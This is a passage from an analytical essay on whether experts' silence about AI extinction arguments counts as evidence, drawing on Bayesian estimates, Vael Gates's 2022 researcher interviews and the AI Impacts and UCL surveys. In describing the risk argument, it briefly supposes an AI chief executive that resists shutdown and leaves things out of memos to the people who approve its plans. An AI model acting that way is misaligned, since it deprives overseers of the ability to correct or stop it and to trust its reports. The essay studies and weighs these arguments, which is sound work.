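| Chance of a good-looking rebuttal if it is sound | 10% | 40% |
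| Likelihood ratio for silence | 1.3 | 6 |
| Belief in the argument after silence | 56% | 86% |
| Belief in the argument after a good-looking rebuttal | 25% | 31% |

The reader's initial estimate also matters. Someone who gave the argument a 10% chance of being sound would end up at 12.5% in the first case and 40% in the second.

If each step in McGrew's questions succeeds 67% of the time, the result is 30%. To reach 90%, each step would have to succeed more than 96% of the time. That is hard to believe of an argument that for years circulated mainly on blogs and in the reports of a small institute. The 30% figure looks much closer to the truth, at least for the period before Bostrom's book.

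Silence can count slightly against an argument, because experts may reply to claims that seem respectable and ignore those that seem obviously wrong. If 5% of obviously bad arguments and 10% of sound ones drew a good-looking rebuttal, the likelihood ratio for silence would be 0.9/0.95, and belief in the argument would fall from 50% to 49%. Most astronomers have never written a detailed rebuttal of astrology, and people don't take this as evidence for astrology. Karnofsky at first interpreted the silence on AI similarly. He later decided that he had been wrong about these experts, but experts do ignore bad arguments on other subjects.

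All these figures are guesses. Milstead quotes Lange's view that historians have to rely on their "hunches", and suggests working with the strongest and weakest probabilities one could reasonably grant. Duncan is more doubtful. He points out that Bayes' theorem can't produce numbers unless somebody puts numbers in, and he thinks an audience accepts an argument from silence mainly because it trusts the person making it. He is probably right about how such arguments persuade people, but that is a good reason to write the figures down, because a reader who isn't qualified to dispute an expert's judgement can still ask why the chance of a rebuttal should be 90%.

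The calculation also covers only one argument. Even if a rebuttal convinced everybody that Carlsmith's six steps were unsound, AI could still cause a catastrophe in a way those steps don't describe.

### Many silent experts

McGrew's questions are about a single author, but thousands of people could have answered the risk argument, so it seems that their silences should add up. Suppose each of 100 experts has a 2% chance of publishing a good-looking rebuttal if the argument is unsound and a 0.5% chance if it is sound. One expert's silence is almost no evidence, since it is only 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, times as likely if the argument is sound. But if the experts decide independently, their ratios multiply to about 4.6, which raises a 50% belief that the argument is sound to 82%. With a thousand experts, the ratio would be about four million, and the reader would be practically certain.

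This result is absurd because the calculation assumes that the experts decide independently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that something keeps the whole field quiet whether or not the argument is sound. Perhaps everyone regards the subject as science fiction, or nobody can get such work published. In the remaining 20% of cases, the experts decide for themselves as before. The probability that all 100 stay silent is then 0.92 if the argument is sound and 0.83 if it is unsound. The ratio is 1.1, and belief in the argument goes to 53%.

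Silence from more experts would not be stronger evidence. If a thousand people are silent, the shared reason almost certainly explains it, so their silence is hardly any evidence about the argument, and the ratio falls to nearly 1. Even if sound arguments never attracted mistaken rebuttals, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, for any number of experts. This would change if the shared reason depended on whether the argument was sound, for example if whole fields tended to avoid arguments they had tried and failed to answer. So finding out why the experts are silent is more useful than counting them.

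Deference is one possible shared reason for silence, and Duncan gives a good example. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the person who took a racehorse from its stable. The dog might also have been asleep, drugged or fed by the intruder, but neither Dr Watson nor the police inspector raises these possibilities. Duncan suggests that they trust Holmes's expertise. If so, the silence of these two competent critics is evidence of Holmes's reputation, but very little evidence about the dog. Researchers may likewise be quiet about AI risk because they assume that Hinton, or LeCun, must have thought it through.

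Historians of religion face the same problem when many early writers fail to mention something. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a blog post about whether early Christian writers knew the story of Jesus's empty tomb, treats their collective silence as one piece of evidence. The question is then whether that silence is more probable if the story is false than if it is true. This avoids treating the silences as independent when they may have a common cause. The post also criticises an argument for relying on the word "perhaps", because showing that something is possible does not show that it is probable. Likewise, "perhaps the experts are busy" does little to weaken the inference from silence until somebody says how likely it is that all of them were too busy.

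### Evasions and weak replies

Never having written about a question is different from refusing to answer it. Young and colleagues had 325 British participants read short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about the results of the government's tax reforms. Participants tended to take his silence as evidence against the answer he would have liked to give. This inference was stronger when he was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question was asked in Parliament, where participants had been told that lying was illegal. The experiment shows how people reason, which may not be how they should, but the inference is sensible because a well-informed minister who could truthfully claim success would normally do so.

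By the same reasoning, if the head of an AI company refused to say that its products were safe, that would be worth noticing, since he presumably wants people to believe they are. Most researchers' silence is different because nobody has publicly asked them, and many may have no firm view. In the model that Young and colleagues use, silence is weaker evidence if the source may not know the answer. If Karnofsky was right that no academic field had the relevant expertise, the silence of any one field should count for little.

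Other experts have spoken without addressing the point at issue. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, distinguishes saying nothing from speaking but staying silent on a particular matter. LeCun's remarks about the coffee-fetching robot are an example of the second, because they don't discuss whether safeguards would hold for a system more capable than its designers.

A weak reply can hurt the sceptic's case more than no reply. It shows that the critic knew of the argument and was willing to discuss it, so ignorance and lack of time are less likely explanations, and the critic may have had nothing better to say. Suppose a capable critic writing a long essay would produce a strong reply 60% of the time if the argument were unsound and 20% of the time if it were sound. A weak essay would then be twice as likely if the argument were sound (80% versus 40%), which would raise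 a 50% belief that it is sound to 67%. In a two-minute interview, the chances of a strong reply might be 5% and 2%. A weak interview would then be only about 1.03 times as likely if the argument were sound, so it should change almost nobody's mind. This is one reason to be cautious about judging LeCun or Pinker by what they say to journalists.

If the AI risk argument had one glaring hole, critics would probably keep pointing to it. They have instead raised many different objections, which is mild evidence that no such hole exists. But we would also see varied objections if the argument had, say, six steps with a modest weakness in each.

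### Can a reader discount anything this way?

Someone who finds so many reasons to discount silence may seem able to explain away any outcome. Yudkowsky describes the general worry in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*: "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge". His example is the California politician Earl Warren, who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because it convinced him they were waiting for the right moment. Sabotage would presumably have alarmed him too, so neither outcome could have reassured him.

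A sceptic would be in Warren's position if he took silence to mean that the risk argument was beneath notice and a long rebuttal to mean that it was wrong. Silence and a rebuttal cannot both lower belief in the argument, because a reader who expected to end up less convinced either way could change his mind before looking. In the first worked case, the reader starts at 50%. Silence occurs 80% of the time and raises his belief to 56%, while a good-looking rebuttal occurs 20% of the time and lowers it to 25%, so the average stays at 50%. If silence is weak evidence for the argument because rebuttals are rare, then a rebuttal is strong evidence against it. Believers can also explain any outcome if they say that silence strongly supports them and that Thorstad's paper makes no difference.

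The discount should also apply to other subjects. If a reader thinks an unsound argument of this sort has only a 30% chance of drawing a good rebuttal, he can't treat the lack of replies to an obscure economic theory he likes as strong evidence for it. He also can't keep the 30% estimate forever. As more people read the risk arguments and more journals publish on them, the chance that somebody will find and write up a real flaw rises, so continued silence becomes stronger evidence that the arguments are sound.

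*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that, under certain conditions, failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis lowers its probability. The person searching must be unsure how many good arguments there are. The more there are, the more probable the hypothesis must be, and the less likely it must be that he has found none. If he knew how many there were, his failure to find any must give him no further evidence about the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the AI risk argument is unsound, the good arguments for it are rebuttals, so under these conditions failing to find one makes the risk argument more likely to be sound. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, so it is consistent with a shift from 50% to 51%.

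But the theorem applies equally to the hypothesis that AI will destroy humanity, so a lack of good arguments for catastrophe counts against it. Eva and Hartmann acknowledge this and say that people who consider only one side will usually be guilty of "selective epistemic vision". Chalmers's request for a canonical source and Thorstad's doubts about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit both suggest gaps in the case for catastrophe. If these gaps are real, they may be stronger evidence than the missing rebuttals, because believers have spent many years trying to state and defend their case, while most critics have hardly tried to refute it. Bensinger and Thorstad disagree about whether the gaps are real.

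## What reasons do researchers give for not answering?

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the future of AI and asked what they thought of the main steps in the AI risk argument. Gates (2022) described the project in a talk later that year. The interviews show how ordinary researchers responded in private when someone explained the argument to them, which the published remarks of famous sceptics cannot show. The researchers' forecasts are mostly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT.

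### The interviewees and the questions

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates emailed strangers and offered to pay them, but later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to talk, so the random selection didn't produce a representative sample. Gates thought those who agreed tended to be friendly people who had time and liked discussing their work or wanted the money. The email didn't mention AI safety, though, so people are unlikely to have agreed or refused because of their opinions about it.

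The 97 were mostly young, with an average age of about 31. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors. Nobody would have expected many of them to publish a long reply to Bostrom, whatever they thought of his arguments.

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post by Gates, introduces eleven of the conversations, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates explained the alignment problem with an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to turn such wishes into something a machine can optimise. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates used the same example to explain instrumental convergence. The chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut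 it down, or it notices that people approve its plans after reading a one-page memo and leaves things out of the memo.

These claims are weaker than those in the full argument. Someone could agree that a badly aligned AI chief executive is dangerous and still think it would only ruin a company. The interviews therefore don't show how many researchers accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

### How the answers divided

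One person did most of the work of tagging the transcripts by theme, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. The team admits the tagging was "somewhat haphazard". The taggers knew what the study was about, and Gates did not systematically check their work.

The team counted researchers as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. Of the 95 who answered, 55 accepted the alignment argument. But 58 also rejected it at some point, so at least 18 took both positions in one conversation. If the team had counted everyone who ever rejected the argument as rejecting it, at most 37 would have accepted it. For the argument about instrumental incentives, 55 of 91 accepted it under the team's rule, and at most 40 would have under the stricter one. Many of these researchers seem to have been working out a view as they spoke.

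Those who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch the failures before anyone released the system. Some said that designers would not choose an objective that led to such outcomes, or that alignment need not be perfect. Others said that people are also badly aligned with one another, which suggested to them that things could only get so bad. The main objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that nobody would design the objective that way and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

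LeCun gave nearly the same two answers to the story of the coffee-fetching robot. That so many researchers gave them suggests that the field has a standard objection, which its members may think too obvious to write up. An hour's conversation can show that a researcher holds this objection, but not whether it withstands the usual response, that safeguards may fail on a system more capable than its designers.

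About 22% disagreed with the first premise and thought humanity would never build advanced AI, usually because they could not see the progress of the time leading to it. Nine of the 30 people who said "never" also gave a date at another point in the interview.

### Why they left the problem to others

Gates also asked many of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some answer, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would first have to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that they were not at the forefront of the relevant research, or that they would want to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

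Gates's standard questions covered whether people would work on alignment, but not whether they would rebut the case for it, which is a different matter. The answers are still informative because they come from both sides. Among the 50 people who said whether they accepted the alignment argument and whether they would work on alignment, 69% of those who had not accepted the argument said no to the work, as did 68% of those who had. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments about working on alignment, to spare them frustration, so the comparison leaves out many of the firmest sceptics.

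Some researchers haven't rebutted AI risk arguments because they don't know the literature exists. About 76% of those surveyed had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Unfamiliarity explains less of the disagreement, since researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument than those who hadn't.

### The guess that silent experts have good reasons

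At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees again, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had seemed interested in alignment research.

About 45% of the people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect from the interview, compared with about 60% of the rest. The question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, and people who enjoyed a conversation may overstate its influence when the same interviewer writes to ask. Even so, the result counts against the idea that the unconvinced had thought the matter through and settled it, because a researcher with a worked-out reason for dismissing an argument should not be much affected by hearing it explained for an hour.

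The AI researcher David Krueger once made an assumption similar to Karnofsky's. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 New Scientist essay, he recalls that he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but assumed his colleagues had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. By 2012, several cycles of hype had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

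Gates's figures on who had heard of alignment fit that last remark. But Krueger and Karnofsky both ended up worried, and researchers who looked into it and found their colleagues' reasons convincing would have had little cause to write an essay about it. Krueger's and Karnofsky's testimony shows that some silent experts lacked good reasons, but not how many.

It also shows how deference to silent colleagues can reinforce itself. Krueger kept quiet too when he was younger, so a newcomer would have drawn the same wrong conclusion from his silence.

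### "No details, no evidence"

Critics complained of vagueness again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning. Fortune (2026) wrote in its headline that he had failed to answer the "most essential question". According to the Albanian news site Mesazhi, the BBC spoke to several former employees of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted the warnings. Some reacted with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". They said that claims about extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons but had not explained how that would happen. A former OpenAI employee who knew him there thought his fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail.

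Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, came closer to an objection when he told the BBC there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Few versions of the risk argument depend on inevitability. Each of Carlsmith's six steps can be uncertain and the overall probability can still be high enough to worry about. If Fraser meant that there is no good evidence that such goals are even likely, he was briefly making Thorstad's point.

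The people the BBC interviewed were reacting to a warning on social media and the publicity that followed. Fortune suggested that this warning might be the first about AI to reach the mainstream, so it is probably the only version of the argument that many people have seen. It is fair to call it vague, but Carlsmith states his premises, so his readers can dispute them.

Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026, explained the laughter without sharing the doubts behind it. He told the BBC that people in the industry joke partly because they have heard for many years that AI might kill everyone. On his account, joking about the argument doesn't necessarily show contempt for it.

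Critics can't find a step to attack in a vague argument, so they would stay quiet whether or not it is sound. But unsound arguments are probably vague more often, since stating the steps exactly tends to expose the bad one. Suppose that 60% of unsound arguments and 40% of sound ones are vague, and that vague arguments go unanswered 95% of the time and precise ones 70% of the time. Then 85% of unsound arguments and 80% of sound ones go unanswered, so a reader who gave an argument a 50% chance of being sound would lower that to about 48% on learning that no one had answered it. A reader who already knows the argument is vague shouldn't lower the estimate again for the silence.

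Krueger says that people often dismiss the concern that AI could kill everyone because no safe experiment can definitively show whether it would. Some of Gates's interviewees likewise wanted examples from current systems before they would take up the subject. This attitude is reasonable in a laboratory science, where abstract arguments about new phenomena often turn out wrong. But people who hold it would stay silent whether or not the argument was sound, so their silence is no evidence either way. The attitude should weaken as experiments on real systems give them more to examine.

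### Too far away

In 2022 most of Gates's interviewees thought advanced AI was distant. Of the 73 who expected it to arrive at some point, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years, and some gave more than one range. Researchers who don't expect to live to see advanced AI have an obvious reason to work on other things instead of answering arguments about its risks.

These researchers would have been just as quiet if they were wrong about the dates, and even if they were right, the argument could still be sound over a longer horizon. Their silence is therefore no evidence for or against the second premise. Their view that the technology wasn't close bears a little on the first, since they were specialists, but many of them underestimated how fast it would move. None of the sceptical staff in Mesazhi's account of the BBC interviews relied on the technology being far off. They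 worked at companies, while most of Gates's interviewees were academics, so the difference may be between groups as much as over time.

### More pressing harms

Seventeen of Gates's interviewees volunteered that they were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and eleven thought other large risks to humanity were more dangerous. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), a technology journalist takes the first view, saying he fears people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others more than he fears the AI.

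Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises a BBC article in which Emily Bender calls AI companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Critics in the article are concerned about harms including environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Philip Ball's essay in Prospect also blames the industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. He complains that journalists repeat the companies' predictions and seldom ask for evidence.

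One claim is that companies spread fear of AI because it helps them. Coxon denied this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is only his account of unnamed colleagues, but the heads of some of the largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have mostly played the danger down, which would be odd if fear were simply good for business.

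The other claim is that attention to extinction makes people care less about present harms, or makes governments do less about them. This can be checked without deciding whether the risk argument is sound. Researchers could show some people stories about extinction and others stories about something else, then ask both groups how much they worry about bias, surveillance or lost jobs. They could also check whether newspapers and legislatures give these subjects less attention when extinction is in the news. Jain, for one, told the BBC about several concrete risks that need preventing, such as users and hackers getting round a model's safety restrictions, but remarks from people who hold both concerns can't settle the question.

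A critic who considers talk of extinction a distraction has a reason to write about something else instead of replying to Carlsmith's fourth step. But the argument could be sound even if talk of extinction is a distraction. To justify not replying, the critic needs some ground for thinking the extinction risk is small, because nobody would call a warning about a large and imminent risk a distraction. If he reached that view by studying the argument, he has left out a judgement that readers would like to see. If he reached it by looking at who was making the argument, he would have dismissed a sound argument just as easily.

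### Why dignify it?

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast about exaggerated claims for AI. In the episode *AI Hell in a Handbasket*, Bender and Hanna (2025) give its slogan as "ridicule as praxis" (roughly, mockery as a form of activism), and Bender adds that recording the episodes is cathartic for them both. They don't always choose mockery over long argument, since the episode opens with news of their book.

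People who believe that serious discussion gives an idea standing have a reason to joke about it instead of replying, since a detailed rebuttal suggests that the claim deserved one. Jones's complaint gives a similar reason not to reply. If the companies profit every time somebody repeats their predictions, they may also profit a little from a careful refutation.

Critics can reason this way only after deciding that the argument is bad, as astronomers have decided about astrology, so this reason should keep more of them silent when the argument is unsound than when it is sound. The difference is small if experts decide quickly. Krueger says they did, and that they judged the argument by its resemblance to science fiction. A sound argument about superintelligent machines would also resemble science fiction.

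Fear of looking foolish can also silence people who accept the argument. If Coxon is right that insiders soften in public what they say in private, some of the people who stay quiet are worried about AI risk.

### Waiting for a colleague

Gates's team got the impression that many researchers think companies, governments or society in general are dealing with the problem. The same belief could keep a critic from writing a rebuttal. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

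Suppose that N experts all know of the same flaw in an argument. Each of them gets a benefit b if at least one person publishes it, and anyone who publishes pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. An expert would rather pay the cost than have nobody publish, but would like it best if a colleague did the work. If the experts are alike and can't coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each of them stays silent with the same probability q. Publishing gives an expert b − c for certain. Staying silent gives b unless the other N − 1 experts are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Nobody has a reason to change only when the two amounts are equal, so q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N stay silent is then

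q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If writing costs half of what each expert gains from having the flaw published, the results are as follows.

| Experts who know of the flaw | Chance that a given expert writes | Chance that nobody writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

Having more experts makes a rebuttal less likely, because each relies more on the others to write it. If the effort of writing one is half the benefit each expert gets from the correction, a flaw that everyone in a very large field can see goes unpublished half the time. If sound arguments went unrebutted 90% of the time, a reader who gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound would raise that to 64% on seeing no rebuttal. If the experts thought the flaw barely worth correcting, with the effort at nine-tenths of the benefit, ten of them would all stay silent 89%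 of the time, and their silence would hardly change the reader's belief. If the effort exceeded the benefit, none of them would ever write.

Real experts differ from one another more than the experts in the model do. A PhD student in computer vision would do better to finish a paper in their field than to publish a reply, but a philosopher such as Thorstad is paid to write papers about whether arguments work. Under the model, we would expect rebuttals from people who give up little by writing them, and they may not be the people who know most about AI. The model also fits the replies by Karnofsky and by the contributors to the symposium on Chalmers's article, since someone who is personally asked to reply can't assume that a colleague will do it.

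None of the researchers in these accounts said they had looked hard for a flaw in the argument and failed to find one. That reason would be stronger evidence for the argument than any of the others, because researchers would rarely give it if the argument were unsound. But its absence isn't very reassuring for sceptics, because people don't like to admit defeat. A researcher who had failed to find a flaw would also probably accept the argument, and so would no longer be one of the unconvinced experts whose silence needs explaining.

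## What do the researchers who write nothing believe?

Surveys can reach researchers who have never published anything about AI risk. The most widely quoted ones come from the research organisation AI Impacts. Katja Grace, whose collection of counterarguments Nielsen recommended, has led four rounds there since 2016. In December 2024 her team emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and the team analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reported them.

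The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across this and two similar questions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A median of 10% means that about half the respondents answered 10% or higher, not that one researcher in ten expects a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* corrects the same misreading of the 2022 results.

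### Four rounds

In 2016 the team told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2022 round added two questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, one about AI advances in general and one about people losing control of AI systems. The 2023 round added a third, about this happening within 100 years. To keep the survey short, the team gives each respondent one of these three questions at random.

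| Round | Question | Median answer | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome, given machines that outdo people at every task | 5% | Somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 17% |
| 2023 | The same | 5% | 15% |
| 2024 | The same | 10% | 10% |

The doubling in 2024 is less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until half of them give 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023 that share was already 47% on the main question, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Across all three extinction questions it went from about 47% to 51%. The mean on the main question went from 16.2% to 18.3%. (The 2023 mean appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), as a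 benchmark for a Harvard audience whose own median lay between 40% and 60%.)

A rise this small could come from a change in who replied. If researchers who give at least 10% had become 20% more likely to reply, relative to everyone else, between the two rounds, the share would have gone from 47% to 51% without anybody changing their mind. The series hasn't risen steadily either. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

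### The nine in ten who didn't reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. A larger sample doesn't remove it. If AI Impacts had drawn 1,489 researchers at random and all of them had answered, the 51% would rarely have been off by more than three points by chance. But about nine in ten of the people it contacted didn't answer, and nobody knows what they would have said.

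The possible range is easy to work out:

share of everyone invited = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the response rate, p is the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and q is the share of non-respondents who would have done so. With r at 10% and p at 51%, respondents contribute 5.1 percentage points and non-respondents contribute anywhere from 0 to 90, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%. The missing answers could put the median anywhere from 0% to 100%.

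Whatever the researchers who didn't reply believe, about 760 people with papers at leading venues gave AI at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity or permanently disempowering it. Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about such risks, and these replies show that this is false.

The extremes also require very odd behaviour. The share could be 5% only if every invited researcher who gives at least 10% replied and only one in twenty of the rest did. A more realistic question is how much more readily worried researchers would have to reply for the survey to mislead us.

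| How readily researchers who give at least 10% replied, compared with the rest | Share of everyone invited who give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 68% |
| Equally | 51% |
| Twice as readily | 34% |
| Five times as readily | 17% |
| Ten times as readily | 9% |

A modest response bias would lower the share of researchers who are worried from half to a third, which is still a lot of researchers. Lowering it to a tenth would take a very large bias, with more than half of the worried researchers replying to an unsolicited email that only one in twenty of the others answered.

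### Did worried researchers reply more?

Grace answers this question in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients could see three pages of questions before answering any, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest.

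The team also compared response rates between groups. Women replied about 66% as often as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia replied 84% as often and thought extinction or disempowerment more likely, so a more balanced sample would have been slightly more worried. These gaps are much smaller than those needed to turn half into a tenth, but a strong opinion about AI risk might affect people's willingness to reply much more than demographics do.

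Some people did decline because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned the likely consequences of such research, such as attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of other problems. Grace estimates from this tiny poll that something like 10% of non-respondents declined for such reasons, which she thinks is probably too high. If that figure is right, all of those people would have given an estimate below 10%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, then the 51% would fall to 46%.

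Her best evidence comes from people who had hardly considered the subject. In 2023 the team asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result, because people with no interest in a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote it.

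The result is limited as evidence about AI. If people who can't remember thinking about the question give the same median answer as people who have read about it, studying the arguments has little effect on the median. The result shows that researchers do not rule out a catastrophe when asked about one.

The 2024 round has weaknesses that the 2023 checks don't cover. The response rate fell by a third between the two rounds. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds people to survey.

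### What the critics object to

Some critics object to the questions as well as the sample. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. He is right that the question on long-run outcomes begins with that assumption, but the three questions about extinction do not, and their median answers were at least as high.

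Dietterich stayed out because of his views, which is the kind of bias the team worries about. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, had a different reason. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to reply. That may well be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell's other complaint is harder to answer, because a higher response rate wouldn't fix it. The team doesn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI and ethics, where she would expect different views.

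Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". His objection matters because a researcher who writes 10% may be thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus or of a war that AI makes more likely, and neither requires an AI system to pursue power of its own. The survey's figures therefore don't show whether researchers accept Carlsmith's six steps.

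The question about losing control of AI is closer to those steps. In 2023, 51% of the people who were asked it gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the question about AI advances in general. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but researchers evidently don't have a settled number in mind.

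There are other signs of this. In the 2024 round, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the answer was 2098. Grace and colleagues also mention another team's experiment, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. It is unknown whether AI researchers would react the same way. In 2023, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes, which is some evidence that practice with small probabilities wouldn't lower the estimates.

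Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and Grace agrees that their predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". They draw different but compatible conclusions about what to do with such guesses. Dietterich would fund research into each risk. Grace thinks the guesses justify looking into the risk seriously, and that policymakers who ignore them will be relying on somebody else's guesses without admitting it.

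### One worry each

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what 3,718 of them wrote. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Hype was the chief concern of 5.1%. One respondent dismissed the idea of "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and was worried about how people would use much stupider systems.

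O'Donovan and colleagues think that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty. They offer their own 3% figure to correct the emphasis on speculative risks. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence.

Non-response is an even bigger problem for this survey. The team invited 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of the people invited, and AI Impacts cites that lower rate against the survey. The team offered no payment, whereas AI Impacts paid respondents $50. By the same worst-case arithmetic, anywhere from 0.1% to 96% of all invited authors could name existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people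 who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

The bigger problem is with the inference from the 3%. Respondents could name only one concern, so the fact that only 4.5% named bias, for example, doesn't mean the other 95% consider it unimportant. The survey also contains evidence against the "normal technology" reading. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

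### Can both surveys be right?

The answers are compatible, as Portfolio.hu points out, because someone can think an extreme risk isn't negligible and still worry more about other problems. There is direct evidence that many researchers do. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the same one that produced the 10% median, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figures were 46% and 43% for two scenarios involving powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

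It is still a little odd that respondents worry more about deepfakes. A 10% chance of extinction means hundreds of millions of deaths on average, and someone who took that number literally would probably worry about it more. Perhaps people worry most about harms they can already see. Or perhaps researchers write "10%" to mean "I can't exclude it", without having treated it as a real chance of dying. Grace doubts that respondents mean something much smaller, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She is probably right that few of them mean one in a million, but the gap between their estimates and their worries suggests that many aren't strongly committed to their estimates.

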